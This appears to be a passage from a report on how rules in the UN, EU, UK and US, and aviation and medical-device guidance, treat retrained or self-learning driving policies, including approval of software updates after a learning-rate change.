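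FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, took the strictest position on learning after release. In a presentation, Krid (2021) set out FIA's view that self-learning functions should not be allowed in operation. The car manufacturers' association OICA agreed with FIA about online learning at a 2022 meeting, recorded with FIA's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). OICA also supported the view that a new version of AI software relevant to an approval needs approval itself. UNECE's later guidance, *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), is looser, recommending that updates should not *significantly* modify certified functions without resuming certification.

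The stricter rule would make separate learning in each car unworkable. If 1,000 cars each learned separately and updated their policies once a day, they would produce 365,000 versions a year. At one hour per approval, checking them would take about 200 people working full time. If the developer pooled the fleet's data and released one new policy a month, there would be 12 versions a year to check. GlobalAutoRegs records an earlier debate about learning in individual cars as opposed to learning across a fleet.

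How the looser rule applies depends on what "significantly" means. Suppose the old and new policies choose the same action in 99.9% of decisions. At ten decisions a second, they differ on average once every 100 seconds, or 360 times in a ten-hour day. Most of those differences may be harmless, but one could involve a child stepping into the road. The size of the learning-rate change can't be used to tell the harmless differences from the dangerous ones. According to GlobalAutoRegs, system updates and thresholds were still listed as open items in spring 2026. The group responsible expects to finish its proposed amendments to both texts by January 2029.

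In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed a different approach, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. Authorities would assess the manufacturer's system for managing AI, including how it develops, tests and changes its models, and would not have to re-approve each model update. This would let a manufacturer correct a dangerous policy sooner. But the authorities would need to recognise a badly run training process, and they have no agreed basis for auditing one. At another meeting that month, Japan raised a related concern about end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does the whole driving task. Their behaviour can be hard to reproduce, and the cause of an accident can be hard to find.

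### Rules on updates in the EU, the UK and the US

Type approval is an authority's confirmation that a vehicle model meets the rules. Under UN Regulation No. 156, which has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024, a manufacturer needs a certified process for managing software updates. For each update, it must record what changed and assess whether that affects an approved function. If it does, the manufacturer must go to the approval authority before releasing the update. In September 2026, a UN group was still discussing how to add the software-update rules to several other regulations.

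The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) adds rules for fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles in predefined areas or on fixed routes, as well as automated parking. The driving software has its own identification number. The manufacturer must show that the system is free of unreasonable risk, defined as a higher risk than a manually driven vehicle poses in a comparable service. An amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), is in force and removed the limit on the number of vehicles for automated parking, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment of Automated Valet* (2026).

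The application form for this approval has an entry for the "means by which the realization of ADS logic is determined" (ADS is short for automated driving system), but none for a learning rate. Training determines much of that logic in a learned policy, so a thorough answer would describe the reward and the training method. Vehicles count as one type only if they don't differ in essential aspects, such as the design of the driving system. A manufacturer can argue that retraining the same network leaves the design unchanged, but that argument gets weaker if each car learns separately and the cars begin to drive differently from one another.

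In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an authorised company responsible for ensuring that its vehicles continue to pass the legal test for self-driving. This duty applies whether a car's behaviour changes through an update or through online learning. The government can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The detailed requirements depend on further regulations, and the government has aimed to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027. The Department for Transport noted in *Artificial Intelligence in road vehicles* (2024) that several UN regulations required a functional-safety assessment, but that UNECE had no framework for assessing AI in a safety-critical system.

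The United States does not require federal approval of vehicles before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which contain no general test of how an automated system drives. If a new driving policy has a safety defect, the manufacturer must recall the vehicles, and it can often fix them with another software update. States can add requirements, such as California's permit for driverless cars.

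The new UN rules don't automatically change this. Each country starts its own process for adopting a Global Technical Regulation and can decide against adoption if it gives notice of the reason, according to *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and plans to accept comments until July 2027. Possible chapters include safety cases and "post-deployment enhancement", which could cover retrained policies.

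### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is more explicit about continued learning, although most of its duties don't apply directly to cars. Article 15 covers the accuracy and robustness of high-risk AI systems. If a system keeps learning after release, its developer must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

For example, the car that stopped yielding early at junctions after a single bad experience never corrected its estimate of how well yielding early works, because it never tried it again. Some exploration would have led it to yield early again and correct the estimate. A developer who removed all exploration as a precaution would need another way to correct the bias, such as tests in a simulator.

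Annex IV of the EU AI Act requires the technical documentation for a high-risk system to cover the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is meant to optimise, the relevance of its parameters, and any changes made later or planned in advance. It doesn't name the learning rate, but a setting that decides whether training succeeds is hard to leave out. Under Article 43, a system can keep learning after release without a new assessment, as long as its developer specified the resulting changes at the first one.

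Most of these rules don't apply directly to type-approved vehicles. Article 2(2) exempts high-risk AI from nearly all of the Act if it is in a product covered by certain older EU laws, including those on vehicle type approval and aviation. Instead, the European Commission has to take the Act's technical requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. These requirements include Article 15 and Article 11, which refers to Annex IV, so a future vehicle regulation could apply the documentation duties and the rule on feedback loops to cars. The requirements don't include the exception for planned changes, so vehicle law would need its own version.

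*The National Law Review* reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponement does not remove the exemption for vehicles.

### Aviation and medical devices

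European aviation guidance is stricter about records and about online learning. The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper's method, called learning assurance, requires evidence that each stage of training was done properly. Developers have to specify the learning algorithm, the objective and the hyperparameters, and document the results of training. They then verify the trained model twice, before and after it is converted to run on the aircraft's hardware, because the conversion can change its behaviour.

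EASA's concept paper applies to models that are frozen at approval and excludes online learning. It also concentrates on methods other than reinforcement learning, so it gives little help with exploration. The paper isn't binding, but in November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on formal specifications based on it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer change a medical device without a new submission if the change follows a plan that the FDA has already approved. The manufacturer submits this "predetermined change control plan" with its application for the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their benefits and risks. The legal basis dates from 2022, and the FDA issued its final guidance for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

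Suppose a plan for software that detects irregular heartbeats permits retraining at learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.001, and requires each new version to find at least 95% of the irregular heartbeats in a fixed set of recordings. The manufacturer can release a version trained at 0.0003 that finds 96%, but not one that finds 94%, however low its learning rate. A plan can also include changes that the software makes automatically, but the manufacturer still has to show that its tests would catch a harmful change.

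Such a plan would be harder to write for a car. The heart recordings stay the same whatever the software outputs, but a driving policy affects the situations the car gets into. If a new policy brakes later, the car gets closer to the one in front, and recordings of the old policy contain no data for testing the new one at that distance. The plan would need simulated drives in which other road users react, and evidence that the simulator is accurate. It could also miss a rare failure that the test scenarios don't include.

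### A retrained policy with a new learning rate

If a developer lowers the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.0001, retrains a driving policy in the same simulator, and sends the frozen result to its cars, the cars will run a different policy. Almost every learned parameter will have changed, even though the code, network layout and reward stayed the same.

The new learning rate belongs in the development log, along with the reason for it and any failed runs. Recording them there would follow AMLAS-RL and fit the documentation that ISO/PAS 8800 requires. The safety case then needs new test results. Under UN Regulation 156, the developer assesses how the change affects approved functions. A change to a policy that controls steering and braking is likely to affect those functions, so the developer should expect to contact the approval authority.

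In the EU, the approval authority decides whether to revise the existing approval, extend it, or require a new one. An extension seems more likely than a new approval if the vehicle's design and permitted routes stay the same, but the rules don't base the decision on how much the learning rate changed. Once Regulation 185 is in force, the approval will also include the safety case and monitoring plan where the regulation applies.

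| Rule | Record | Retest | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 | Impact of the change | Affected safety requirements | No |
| ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 | Reason for the new setting, updated safety case | New policy | No |
| UN Regulation 156 | Software version and effects of the update | As needed to assess the effects | If an approved function is affected |
| EU type approval | Changes to the approval file | If the authority requires it | Revision, extension or new approval |
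| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Depends on further regulations | As needed to show the car still passes the legal test | Depends on the authorisation |
| US federal rules | No specific record of the setting | No prescribed test | No |
| EU AI Act | No direct duty for type-approved cars | No direct duty | No direct duty |
| EASA guidance, for an aircraft | New setting and training results | New model | Under aviation's rules for design changes |
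| FDA plan, for a medical device | As the plan specifies | As the plan specifies | Not if the change follows the plan |

The result would be much the same if the developer had kept the old learning rate and changed only the seed, since that also produces a new policy. A developer who tries 50 learning rates and releases none of the resulting policies needs no approval for any of them. The approval rules therefore give developers no direct reason to prefer a low learning rate in the simulator, but they do encourage releasing updates less often and combining several changes in each, which makes it harder to tell which change caused a problem.
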